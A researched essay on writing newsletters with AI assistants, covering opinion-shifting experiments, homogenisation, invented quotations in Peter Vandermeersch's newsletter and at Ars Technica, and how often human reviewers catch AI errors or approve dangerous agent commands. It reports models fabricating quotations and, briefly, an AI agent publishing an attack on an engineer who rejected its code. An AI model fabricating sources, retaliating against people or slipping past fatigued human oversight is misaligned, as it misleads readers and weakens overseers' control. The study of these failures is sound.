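An editor at Every, a publication about AI, often feels that starting again would be easier than rescuing a text that a model wrote, because the sentences stop making sense when she examines them. She was impressed by how much her colleague Katie Parrott does before drafting. Parrott gives Claude samples of her writing and has it interview her about her preferences. This is sensible and makes the draft sound like Parrott, but it doesn't ensure that the draft is about the right thing.

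In the housing newsletter example, the assistant's draft opens with "The council now expects 340 new homes". Suppose the writer has seen the planning officer's message this time and adds that 90 of the homes are in doubt. The item is now accurate, but it is still mainly about the total. If she had started from her notes, she might have asked why the council is thinking of withdrawing a scheme it was counting a week ago. That is the better story, and she would need to make a phone call before Tuesday to report it.

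A reviewer can correct every sentence in a draft without considering that question. The Columbia Journalism Review article makes the related point that students should learn to organise their own stories because writing and thinking are intertwined.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI assistant, found that writers stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on what the AI suggests. The study calls this "reactive writing". Losing that habit of recall could be serious for a reporter, who remembers much that never reached her inbox and that an assistant therefore can't retrieve, such as an officer's pause on the phone when she asked about a scheme.

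People can also notice that a frame is wrong. The Platformer bot's first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, dealt mostly with whether AI had caused them and with the exact wording of the company's denial. The reporter thought it was mediocre and had Claude compare it with Newton's own columns. Claude concluded that when Newton writes about companies, he looks at who made a decision and who bears the consequences. It then revised the bot's guidelines so that when the bot argued for a verdict, it would also present the best case of the strongest real opponent of that verdict. The reporter, though, was looking for faults and had six years of Newton's columns to compare with the draft, whereas a writer on a deadline hopes there are no faults to find.

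### Experiments with a biased writing assistant

Researchers have tested whether an assistant can shift its user's opinions. They instruct the assistant to favour one side, which no newsletter writer would do on purpose, so that they know which direction of shift to look for.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that was set up to argue for one side. Afterwards everyone answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also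 significantly more likely to say that they held that opinion themselves.

The result for the posts isn't surprising, because accepting a suggestion puts its opinion into the text. The survey result matters more, but something other than persuasion could explain it. Someone who has just submitted a paragraph praising social media may not want to contradict it a minute later.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in March 2026, involving 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As one group typed, GPT-3.5 suggested continuations of about 24 words in favour of testing, which the writers could accept with the tab key. A second group wrote without help.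 A third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote alone, so the researchers could separate the effect of writing with the model from the effect of learning new arguments.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the people who got suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side than those who had no help. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, or that only one in eight moved, from one end of the scale to the other. Either would matter to an editor. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list.

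About 30% of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This finding is less certain because these people chose to refuse every suggestion and may have differed from the others beforehand. But people who refuse arguments for testing are probably less keen on testing on average, which would hide a shift towards it rather than create one.

The second experiment dealt with this problem by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who wrote with the suggestions moved from their earlier opinion towards the one in the suggestions, while people who wrote alone did not.

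Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most rejected outright the idea that it had influenced their thinking.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. They expected the warnings to help, but neither changed the size of the shift. Williams-Ceci was "very surprised", since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. She wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestion, as the writer reads it. The line OpenAI prints under its chat window, *ChatGPT can make mistakes*, is not a promising model for such a warning.

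*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied less on an AI when it was presented to them as having values. This may not protect their opinions, since people in the first experiment shifted their views without accepting any of the AI's suggested text.

Nobody knows yet why the shift happens. Williams-Ceci lists three candidates:

- people adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, to avoid the discomfort of a contradiction;
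- they infer their opinion from their own text, as an outsider would;
- the model's arguments are fresh in their minds when they answer the survey.

The third explanation fits the people who accepted nothing from the model somewhat better than the other two do, although those people may have repeated the model's arguments in their own words. It is also the most worrying explanation for someone who reviews drafts, because it requires only that she read them.

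### Reporters who write from their own notes

All these participants were writing about a topic the researchers had given them, with no reporting to draw on. The housing writer has interviewed the planning officer, has covered the council since the spring and will hear from readers if she gets it wrong. A model should therefore influence her less than it did them about how many homes the council will build. It may influence her just as much about whether that number is the main story, because that is a matter of taste and her notes don't contain the answer.

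The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, considers the objection that the participants didn't understand the technology, and doubts that understanding it would have protected them. The failed warnings also suggest that it wouldn't have. But none of these experiments tested knowledge of housing, which is different from knowing how a language model works.

The suggestions also differ in length. A continuation of 24 words is about one sentence, while Hashim and Heath receive whole drafts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), whose own experiment used single-word suggestions, cites earlier findings that longer suggestions may influence writers' opinions more. If so, a complete draft could have a larger effect than any of the experiments measured. The effect could also be smaller, because a writer given a finished draft reads it instead of composing, and in the first experiment reading the arguments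 had less effect than writing alongside them. That reason would not apply to Hashim, who still composes because he rewrites nearly everything.

An ordinary assistant has no instruction to favour the death penalty, but the mail it works from can still bias its drafts. If developers and their publicity firms write to the housing reporter ten times as often as tenants do, a draft based on her mail may favour the developers. The experiments suggest that she would probably find such a draft balanced.

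The researchers measured opinions shortly after one writing task, and Williams-Ceci does not know whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with use. A newsletter writer who drafts with the same model every Monday would do about fifty such tasks a year. She would also talk to people who disagree with the model during the rest of each week, which could well weaken the effect.

A fairly simple experiment could test the objection about frames directly. Researchers could give sixty working reporters the same interview notes, which would include an easily missed detail that makes the better story. Half would revise a model's draft, and the rest would write their own opening before seeing that draft. Editors who didn't know which group each reporter was in would then judge what each item led with and whether it used the detail.

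Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the experiments, already works like the second group. He told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. The housing writer could do the same in two lines, noting what has changed since last week and what she still doesn't know. This may not protect her opinions, since participants in the second experiment had recorded theirs weeks earlier and their opinions still shifted. But she could compare the draft with her notes, whereas those participants didn't have their earlier answers in front of them when they wrote. VandeHei's method doesn't allow this comparison, because Claude has been responding to his thoughts for a while by the time he has a record of them.

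### Whether different writers' texts become more alike

If thousands of writers react to drafts from the same few models, their newsletters could converge even if each writer is satisfied with her own. A small calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose there are five reasonable angles on a council meeting, and writers working alone choose among them evenly. Two writers then pick the same angle with a probability of 5 × 0.2² = 20%. Now suppose that a model proposes one of the angles 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If both writers always follow it, they match with a probability of

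0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40%

If each journalist follows the model half the time and chooses alone otherwise, the model's most common angle has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, so the chance of a match is 0.4² + 4 × 0.15² = 25%. In this example, moderate use reduces variety only slightly, while complete reliance doubles the chance of a match compared with choosing alone. The result depends heavily on how often the model suggests the same angle.

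Research on essays supports that last point. According to *When Stereotypes GTG*, Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with different models, and how similar the essays became depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) adds that the suggestions shift writing toward Western styles. This would change the style of a writer in Lagos or Delhi more than that of one in Boston, and readers who want a local voice would lose more.

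More recently, PsyPost, the site that published Dolan's article, has reported that scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants. Grant proposals are closer to professional work than volunteers' essays are. But scientists with conventional ideas may be more inclined to use AI, and comparing users with non-users can't by itself rule that out.

Models can be repetitive even with a single user. ARLnow published a generated haiku every day, and Brodbeck found that the model kept writing about rain, moonlight and tranquillity, even when he asked for something completely new. Joe Amditis of the Center for Cooperative Media, who advises local publishers, told Nieman Lab that summaries also sound alike unless the instructions vary with the type of content. Both were describing models from 2023, but by the summer of 2026 the Platformer reporter thought Claude's columns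 had become less formulaic, and partly credited being able to control the style.

Writers mostly exercise this kind of control by giving the model their own archive, as Hashim, Parrott and Platformer did. That should make a newsletter less like other people's, but it also makes it more like the writer's own past issues. Readers may be slower to complain about this kind of sameness. A style guide based on six years of Newton's columns describes how he has approached companies so far, and would not reflect a change of mind he might have been about to make.

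Newton has changed what he publishes. Roush (2026), in *How one independent tech journalist is competing with AI*, quotes his April announcement that two of Platformer's staples, link roundups and news analysis, may no longer work so well now that AI can produce them. He is moving towards original reporting and betting on "surprise". Heath similarly thinks access and scoops now matter more to his business than writing speed. Both are well placed to make that bet because chief executives return their calls. A writer whose newsletter offers well-chosen links and sharp comments has fewer alternatives.

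Similarity can also turn into copying. In the spring of 2026 the New York Times cut ties with Alex Preston, who had used AI to write a book review that turned out to plagiarise one in The Guardian. He later apologised. Preston may never have seen the other review, in which case he would not have recognised what his draft had borrowed. A plagiarism checker could have found the overlap before publication, but it would miss the similarity between two reviews if their writers had used the same model and praised the same chapter for the same reason in different words.

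## Invented quotations in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

In his newsletter about how journalism can keep the public's trust, Peter Vandermeersch attributed quotations to named people who had apparently never said them. Alex Preston's review instead repeated words that another critic had written.

### What NRC found

Vandermeersch was editor-in-chief of De Standaard, in Brussels, and of the Dutch newspaper NRC. He then spent six years leading the Irish business of Mediahuis, the Belgian publisher that owns NRC. In October 2025 he became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a role that included exploring "the responsible use of AI in newsrooms". He published his newsletter in Dutch and English, and Mediahuis newspapers in Dublin and Belfast reprinted some of the posts.

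On 19 March 2026 NRC published an investigation of the newsletter, and The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* quotes its findings at length. In 15 of 53 posts, NRC found dozens of quotations that did not appear in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited for them. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements in those publications or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. Mediahuis suspended him and removed eight of his articles from the Irish Independent's website and app.

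Menno van den Bos, a freelancer, did the reporting. Early in March he had asked the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) about a post on its "Journalism 2050" issue that quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. Emily Bell, one of the eight, wrote in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that none of them appeared in the project and that van den Bos could not find the quotations anywhere else.

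Vandermeersch replied to NRC the same day in a post, *I am admitting my mistake*, and conceded that the newspaper was right. He had summarised reports with ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and "Google Notebook" (presumably NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents), and had written from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. He had realised some months earlier that some quotations were wrong. After that he used AI less, but he did not correct the posts.

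Mediahuis described Vandermeersch's suspension as temporary and told The Brussels Times that it was talking to him about how to avoid such situations. It does not seem to have announced how the suspension ended. In December the Polish trade site Press.pl was still presenting the case as a warning, in *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*. The writer, Łukasz Koterba, began by listing his own uses of Claude and ChatGPT, such as brainstorming and finding documents, and added that he had checked everything at the source and typed every sentence himself.

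### From a report to a reprint

The quotations NRC examined came with a published source, such as a news article or a scientific study, so reading the source would have exposed the false ones. But Vandermeersch was working from summaries, which people request mainly to avoid reading long reports. He also published often; NRC counted 53 posts in under six months.

The summary is the first place where a false quotation could have appeared. A language model writes what is likely to come next, so after a name, the word "argues" and an opening quotation mark, it writes something such a person might say about the subject. Perplexity and NotebookLM attach links to their statements, and Vandermeersch could have followed some of them. He said he did not check because he trusted the summaries.

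He then added sentences in quotation marks to his own text. A writer who uses quotation marks claims to give the speaker's exact words, which is a stronger claim than a summary makes and an easy one to check. The writer can search the source for five or six consecutive words from the quotation and look more closely if they don't turn up. Translated quotations are harder to check this way, since a Dutch sentence will never match an English original word for word. This may have helped the Dutch posts escape notice, because a reader who compared the two versions would have expected differences.

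Vandermeersch has not said in detail why he skipped this check. He writes that language models "produce irresistible quotes", which is believable. A writer who hopes to find a sentence in the report that makes his point in a dozen words has little reason to look for problems when he gets one.

He would not have needed to check every quotation. Suppose the post on the "Journalism 2050" issue contained two genuine quotations as well as the eight false ones. Looking up one of the ten at random would have exposed the problem 80% of the time. Looking up two would have missed it only if both were genuine, which has a probability of

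2/10 × 1/9 ≈ 2%

The false quotations seem to have come in clusters, with dozens in 15 posts, probably because one bad summary can contain several. This makes them much easier to find than emails that an assistant has missed in an inbox.

No editor seems to have read the newsletter before it went out. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* presumes that Vandermeersch managed the newsletter himself. Subscribers could have looked up the quotations, but people read newsletters partly to avoid reading the reports.

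Editors at the newspapers that reprinted the posts could have asked Vandermeersch where each quotation came from, as they might ask a new contributor. Nobody has explained publicly why they didn't. One likely reason is that they had reported to him as chief executive only a few months before, and it is awkward to ask a former boss whether his quotations are real. They may also have assumed that a text he had already published needed less checking. Mediahuis guidelines already required direct quotations to contain the words actually spoken.

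Vandermeersch could still have limited the damage when he noticed the errors himself. The Irish Times points out that he should at least have told the editors who had reprinted the material. He admits that he should have corrected the quotations at once, but does not explain why he waited.

Vandermeersch knew the risk, as Fintan O'Toole shows from the newsletter itself in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026). He had written about experts who commented on energy prices and home renovation in British newspapers and turned out not to exist. He had also told newsrooms to invest in "time, verification and scepticism". But a writer who knows that models invent quotations still can't tell from that alone which quotations are invented.

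O'Toole, whom Bell quotes with approval, suspects that Vandermeersch's years as a newspaper executive are to blame, and that the search for responsible uses of AI is really a search for ways to cut jobs. That may be true of some publishers, but it doesn't explain much here, since Vandermeersch was writing a newsletter alone and had no staff to replace. His own explanation, enthusiasm for new tools, fits the facts better.

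### The remark that Emily Bell never made

The newsletter quoted Bell, a professor at Columbia University, as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked her about the remark, she answered, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot."

The sentence could easily have got past an experienced editor. Bell is a real authority on the future of journalism, and she co-hosts a podcast called Journalism 2050, so her name belonged in a post about an issue with that title. Vandermeersch might have noticed if an invented figure for newspaper sales was too high, but "immersive understanding" is too vague to contradict any fact he knew. The remark also accuses nobody, so an editor checking for legal risk would have had no reason to question it.

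The Irish Times calls the line "superficially plausible but clearly inane" and says people who know language models well would recognise it as machine-made, but acknowledges that media executives talked like this long before AI. An editor who rejected every quotation in this style would therefore reject many genuine ones and still miss invented ones that were better written.

One reader who commented on Vandermeersch's apology asked whether he had used AI to write that too, citing the sentence "That was not just careless—it was wrong." The sentence has the same structure as the remark about immersive technology. But language models learned this structure from human writing, so style is weak evidence of AI use, and nobody has shown that he had AI help with the apology.

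Bell had to spend time searching for something she had never said. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, directed her to another person's speech that quoted her on a different subject, and she could report only that she had found nothing. In her article she remembers the invented phrase as "immersive knowledge", while The Irish Times gives it as "immersive understanding". The difference may be due to translation, but nobody can check either version against an original statement because Bell never made one.

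Bell also warns that false quotations are often impossible to remove once they are online, and reprinting makes this worse. A writer who came across the remark and searched for it before March would have found it under the name of an established newspaper, and might reasonably have thought she had verified it. An assistant that searches the web could have found the same page and cited it, this time with a working link. To catch the error, the writer would have to go back to the magazine issue, because any other page containing the remark could be a copy.

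### Whether a paraphrase would have been enough

Vandermeersch writes in his apology that he wrongly put words into people's mouths when he "should have presented them as paraphrases". He adds that in some cases the words reflected his interpretation of what people had said.

A paraphrase can easily become a false quotation. In the housing example, the assistant might summarise the planning officer's email about the scheme the council may withdraw as "The officer is cautious about the total". On Monday evening the writer makes the sentence livelier, or asks the assistant to, and the draft now reads: "We are cautious about the total," the officer said. The wording has barely changed, but the officer never wrote that sentence. The writer, who remembers the gist of the email, would probably accept the quotation because it is close to what the officer meant.

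Removing the quotation marks would fix that sentence but not the others in the table, all of which an assistant could plausibly produce from the same email.

| What the draft attributes | What the email contains | As a quotation | As a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer is cautious about the total | The same point in other words | False wording | Accurate |
| The officer expects the council to withdraw the scheme | The council may withdraw it | False | Still false |
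| The officer blames the developer for the delay | Nothing about the developer | False | Still false |
| The council leader is disappointed | Nothing from the council leader | False | Still false |

The remark attributed to Bell belongs with the last two rows. As she points out, it could not have been a paraphrase, because there was nothing to paraphrase. If, as she writes, none of the other seven people in that post appeared in the project, the same is true of their remarks, and Vandermeersch's remedy would have failed for at least eight of the quotations.

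His explanation could be right about some of the others. When NRC could not find a quotation in the source, that proved the wording was false, but the person might still have made a similar point. The Irish Times asks whether the tools presented invented sentences as direct speech or whether he turned a summary of someone's views into direct speech himself. In the first case, his fault was failing to verify the sentences. The newspaper considers the second a further breach of journalistic standards.

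In his apology, Vandermeersch's phrase "irresistible quotes" suggests that the tools supplied finished quotations, while his regret about paraphrases suggests that he added the quotation marks. Both may have happened, in different posts. The Irish Times also asks whether AI wrote any entire articles. He declined to comment further to the newspaper, and both questions remain open.

Paraphrasing would also have made the errors harder to find. Van den Bos could search a source for quoted words and ask people whether they had said them. If the post had said "Bell believes that journalism should deepen readers' understanding", there would have been no exact words to search for, and Bell might not have objected, since most people in her field believe something similar. The 38 posts in which NRC reported no false quotations may therefore contain inaccurate paraphrases. A writer who responds to the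 scandal by using fewer quotation marks will get caught less often but won't necessarily be more accurate.

O'Toole makes the more fundamental objection that an article written this way is phoney even if it is accurate, because the journalist doesn't know whether it is. This is a good argument against writing from an unchecked summary, whether or not the article uses quotation marks, because anyone who reports what a study found implies that they have checked it. But the case doesn't support O'Toole's conclusion that newsrooms should not use AI at all. Someone who uses an assistant to find the right page of a long report, and then reads that page, knows what it contains.

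### Ars Technica, De Telegraaf and Le Soir

Benj Edwards was the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast. On 13 February 2026 the site published an article he had co-written about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on Shambaugh because he had rejected its code. Edwards had tried to copy Shambaugh's exact words, but Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him.

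Ars took the article down two days later, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher replaced it with Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), which confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site had reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. It later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism confirmed.

Edwards said he had been working from bed with a fever and very little sleep. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes him saying he had tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract "relevant verbatim source material". ChatGPT was also involved, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is labelled "AI generated".

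A language model asked for verbatim quotations may still get them wrong, because it generates the words itself. Developers can prevent invented quotations by having the model return only a location, such as the second sentence of paragraph 12, and having ordinary software copy the text from there. The model could still pick a misleading sentence. Summer Yue's agent had no restriction of this kind.

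A quotation can match the writer's notes and still be worthless if the speaker is not who they claim to be. On 5 March the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf quoted a "Tamara Harema", who said that she and others had chartered a plane out of the Middle East and were organising a second flight. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat could find no such flight and that her photograph appeared to be AI-generated. De Telegraaf eventually removed the photograph. A call to the airport or the charter company might have revealed the problem, whereas comparing her words with a transcript would not have.

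Much less has come out about Le Soir, a French-language newspaper in Belgium. In November 2026, *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI* (van den Broeck, 2026) reported that the newspaper had quietly parted with a journalist who had reportedly used AI without authorisation in "dozens" of articles. The newspaper removed those articles from its website. The headline suggests that Le Soir caught him itself. The articles may have been accurate, since unauthorised use of AI does not necessarily involve fabrication. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reported that two German outlets also deleted articles in June because of undisclosed AI use.

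| Case | Tool | How AI was involved | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandermeersch | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's notebook tool | He wrote from summaries | A journalist who looked up the sources |
| Ars Technica | A tool based on Claude Code, and ChatGPT | Edwards tried to extract exact quotations | The man it misquoted |
| De Telegraaf | Unknown | An interviewee's photograph appeared to be AI-generated | Bellingcat |
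| Le Soir | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Apparently the newspaper |

Shambaugh found the false quotations within two days because the article was about him. Bell was quoted in a single line of a newsletter published on another continent, and seems to have learned of it only when van den Bos got in touch. A writer who waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly from the main subjects of her articles and much less from experts she quoted in passing, even though she is most likely to have taken their quotations from a summary.

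### Cases that nobody catches

These are all cases that somebody caught, so they can't show how often writers publish invented quotations. Four known cases would mean about 20 in total if one in five such writers is found out, or about 800 if one in 200 is, and nobody knows which rate is closer. Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), covers only the main examples that have come to light, and it will grow if either more people start checking or writers make more mistakes.

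The figure of 15 posts out of 53, or 28%, can't be generalized to other newsletters, because Van den Bos examined this one after he already suspected a post in it. The BBC and EBU study's 12% figure for answers with faulty quotations is closer to a general rate, but it describes what the assistants produced before any writer had chosen what to use or checked anything.

The known cases also come disproportionately from people who write about AI and the media, which commentators have called ironic. Invented quotations may simply be more likely to be discovered in this field. Vandermeersch misquoted journalists and media scholars, who know how to trace a quotation and can publish what they find. Shambaugh was already in the news because of an AI agent. If a gardening newsletter contained an invented remark by a retired nurseryman, he might never see it, and his friends would probably assume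 he had said it.

Bell mentions a British commentator's new book that appeared to be full of invented facts and quotations. A few of the web addresses it cited still contained the word "ChatGPT", which made the use of AI easier to detect. The word shows only where the writer got the link, which may still lead to a good source. Removing it without opening the links would make the use of AI harder to detect without making errors any less likely.

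## Whether people catch the errors when they review

The invented quotations in Peter Vandermeersch's writing reached readers because he trusted the summaries and did not look the quotations up. The usual remedy is to have a person read every text before it goes out. How well this works depends on how many errors that person notices. Researchers have measured this by giving people text with errors in it that an AI wrote, or that the people believe an AI wrote, and counting the errors they catch.

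### Why a reviewer trusts the draft

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong information from software and to overlook problems the software has missed, according to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of experts editing scientific writing. The housing writer, for example, might leave a wrong date in her draft, or might never look for the planning officer's request to wait, because the draft doesn't mention it.

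People who miss errors aren't necessarily lazy. Checking takes effort, and when most of a draft is right, most of that effort only confirms it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between effort and benefit. Skipping the check looks less reasonable to a writer whose name is on the text, because she faces the consequences of an error later.

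People can also be biased against AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated. In the paper's own editing task, how much the experts edited a text depended on its stated origin. But more editing doesn't necessarily mean more errors corrected, because a reviewer who dislikes a machine's prose may spend her time changing its wording.

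### How many errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the claim was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

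The share of errors that people caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error in the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks the rules on which emissions count | 31% |

These are favourable conditions for a reviewer. The source was on the same screen as the claim, the rules were printed underneath, and people knew their only job was to judge the figure. They still missed about one in five of the errors they could have found by looking at the right cell.

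The 31% is the more worrying result for a newsletter. A writer who compares the draft with the officer's first email would catch "430 homes" in place of 340, but would need to know which homes were counted to notice that the 340 includes a scheme the council may withdraw.

One of the claims was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions. Only 21% of people accepted it. Reviewers can therefore also introduce errors by "correcting" things that were right.

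The total time people spent on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues accounted for other differences between people, slower reviewers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus made no clear difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence and was limited to the most accurate tenth.

Seeing errors at the start didn't make people better at checking either. Half of the participants first saw three wrong figures and half saw three correct ones, and both groups did about equally well afterwards. Similarly, in the experiments on writing assistants, explicit warnings about bias didn't stop the assistants from influencing people's opinions. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier did let fewer errors through. However, fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptical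 people may also have other habits that make them good checkers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested people on prose, which is closer to checking a newsletter than checking a number in a table is. Participants judged short AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals, covering details such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One article was about feeding predators to keep them from raiding the nests of capercaillies, a kind of grouse. The correct answer said that the share of nests lost to predators fell from 53% to 22%, while the false one gave an equally plausible result, a 35% rise in breeding success.

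Participants had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation of why the answer was right. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as well. People with the explanations also worked faster, but they trusted the answers too much and caught fewer errors. For complex answers, the full article may still be the safest choice.

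The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But a writer who asks her assistant "why did you say the council will confirm on Friday?" is making much the same request, and she may well get a convincing argument for Friday even if nobody mentioned that day.

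Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with errors that nobody had planted. In their study, 475 people recruited online searched the web to check 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. On average, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. That figure includes true sentences that people accepted, so it is not the share of errors caught. In further experiments, people saw various outputs of an AI fact-checker. They relied on it too heavily when they saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence scores. Seeing its search results and quoted evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

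Having a model argue both sides can also make people less influenced by its answer. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated the probability that a model's guess was correct, both before and after interacting with the model. Those who saw arguments for both possible answers moved towards the guess by 1.07 on a log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end up about 74% sure instead of about 83%. In an exploratory analysis, the people who saw both sides were also more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. There was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

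### What expertise adds

Most of these participants were crowdworkers with no stake in the subject. The best figure for experts comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than any of the experiments above suggest.

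A doctor who reviews a medical note was usually at the appointment, so she can compare the text with what she remembers. The housing writer can do the same with a draft about an interview she did herself. When she reads a summary of an email thread she never opened, she has nothing to compare it with, so her position is closer to that of the crowdworkers. According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot.

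The checkers in Jain and colleagues' study got better with practice, and after that even plain evidence from the AI no longer improved their accuracy. Help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. Reading the model's view before forming her own may therefore reduce an experienced reporter's accuracy more than a beginner's.

### Approving many requests in a row

Users also review an agent's requests for permission, such as the cards Claude Duet shows before it sends a message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users had approved roughly 93% of permission prompts.

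A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company ran in the summer with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed the study was about coding. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

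This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue so far, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

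How carefully people review also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Plans are often a matter of taste, so some of those rejections have nothing to do with safety. Still, the gap suggests that people consider one substantial question more carefully than fifty small ones. A writer who approves a newsletter sentence by sentence may read it less carefully than one who reads it through once with the sources open.

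People may also catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues' participants saw a wrong figure in four of the seven scored tables, and those in the study by Irons and colleagues saw errors in about three answers out of ten. The testers at Anthropic's vendor saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Someone who keeps finding errors has a reason to keep looking. A writer whose assistant has been right for six weeks is more like the testers, so the catch rates from the other experiments may overstate how many errors she would catch.

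### The errors that are left

Suppose a draft contains 40 claims that can be checked, and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the draft contains at least one error is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%

If the writer catches 70% of errors, each claim still has a 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9% chance of being wrong when she publishes. The chance that the issue contains an error is then

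1 − 0.991⁴⁰ ≈ 30%

The table gives the result for other catch rates, with the number of faulty issues among 50, roughly a year of weekly newsletters.

| Share of errors caught | Issues published with an error | Out of 50 issues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 35 |
| 31% | 57% | 28 |
| 70% | 30% | 15 |
| 82% | 19% | 10 |
| 95% | 6% | 3 |

Making fewer claims also reduces the chance of publishing an error. If the reviewer still catches 70% of errors, cutting a draft from 40 claims to 20 lowers that chance from 30% to about 17%.

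The 3% is an assumption, but it is not far-fetched. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) asked three AI tools questions about a set of documents and checked the answers for statements that the documents did not support. It found some in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM. If each claim had a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with 17 claims would contain an error about 40% of the time, which matches the rate for ChatGPT and Gemini. With so few answers, NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance.

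The same researchers noticed that unsupported statements tend to cluster. If they do, fewer issues will contain an error than the formula predicts, but the issues with errors will contain several.

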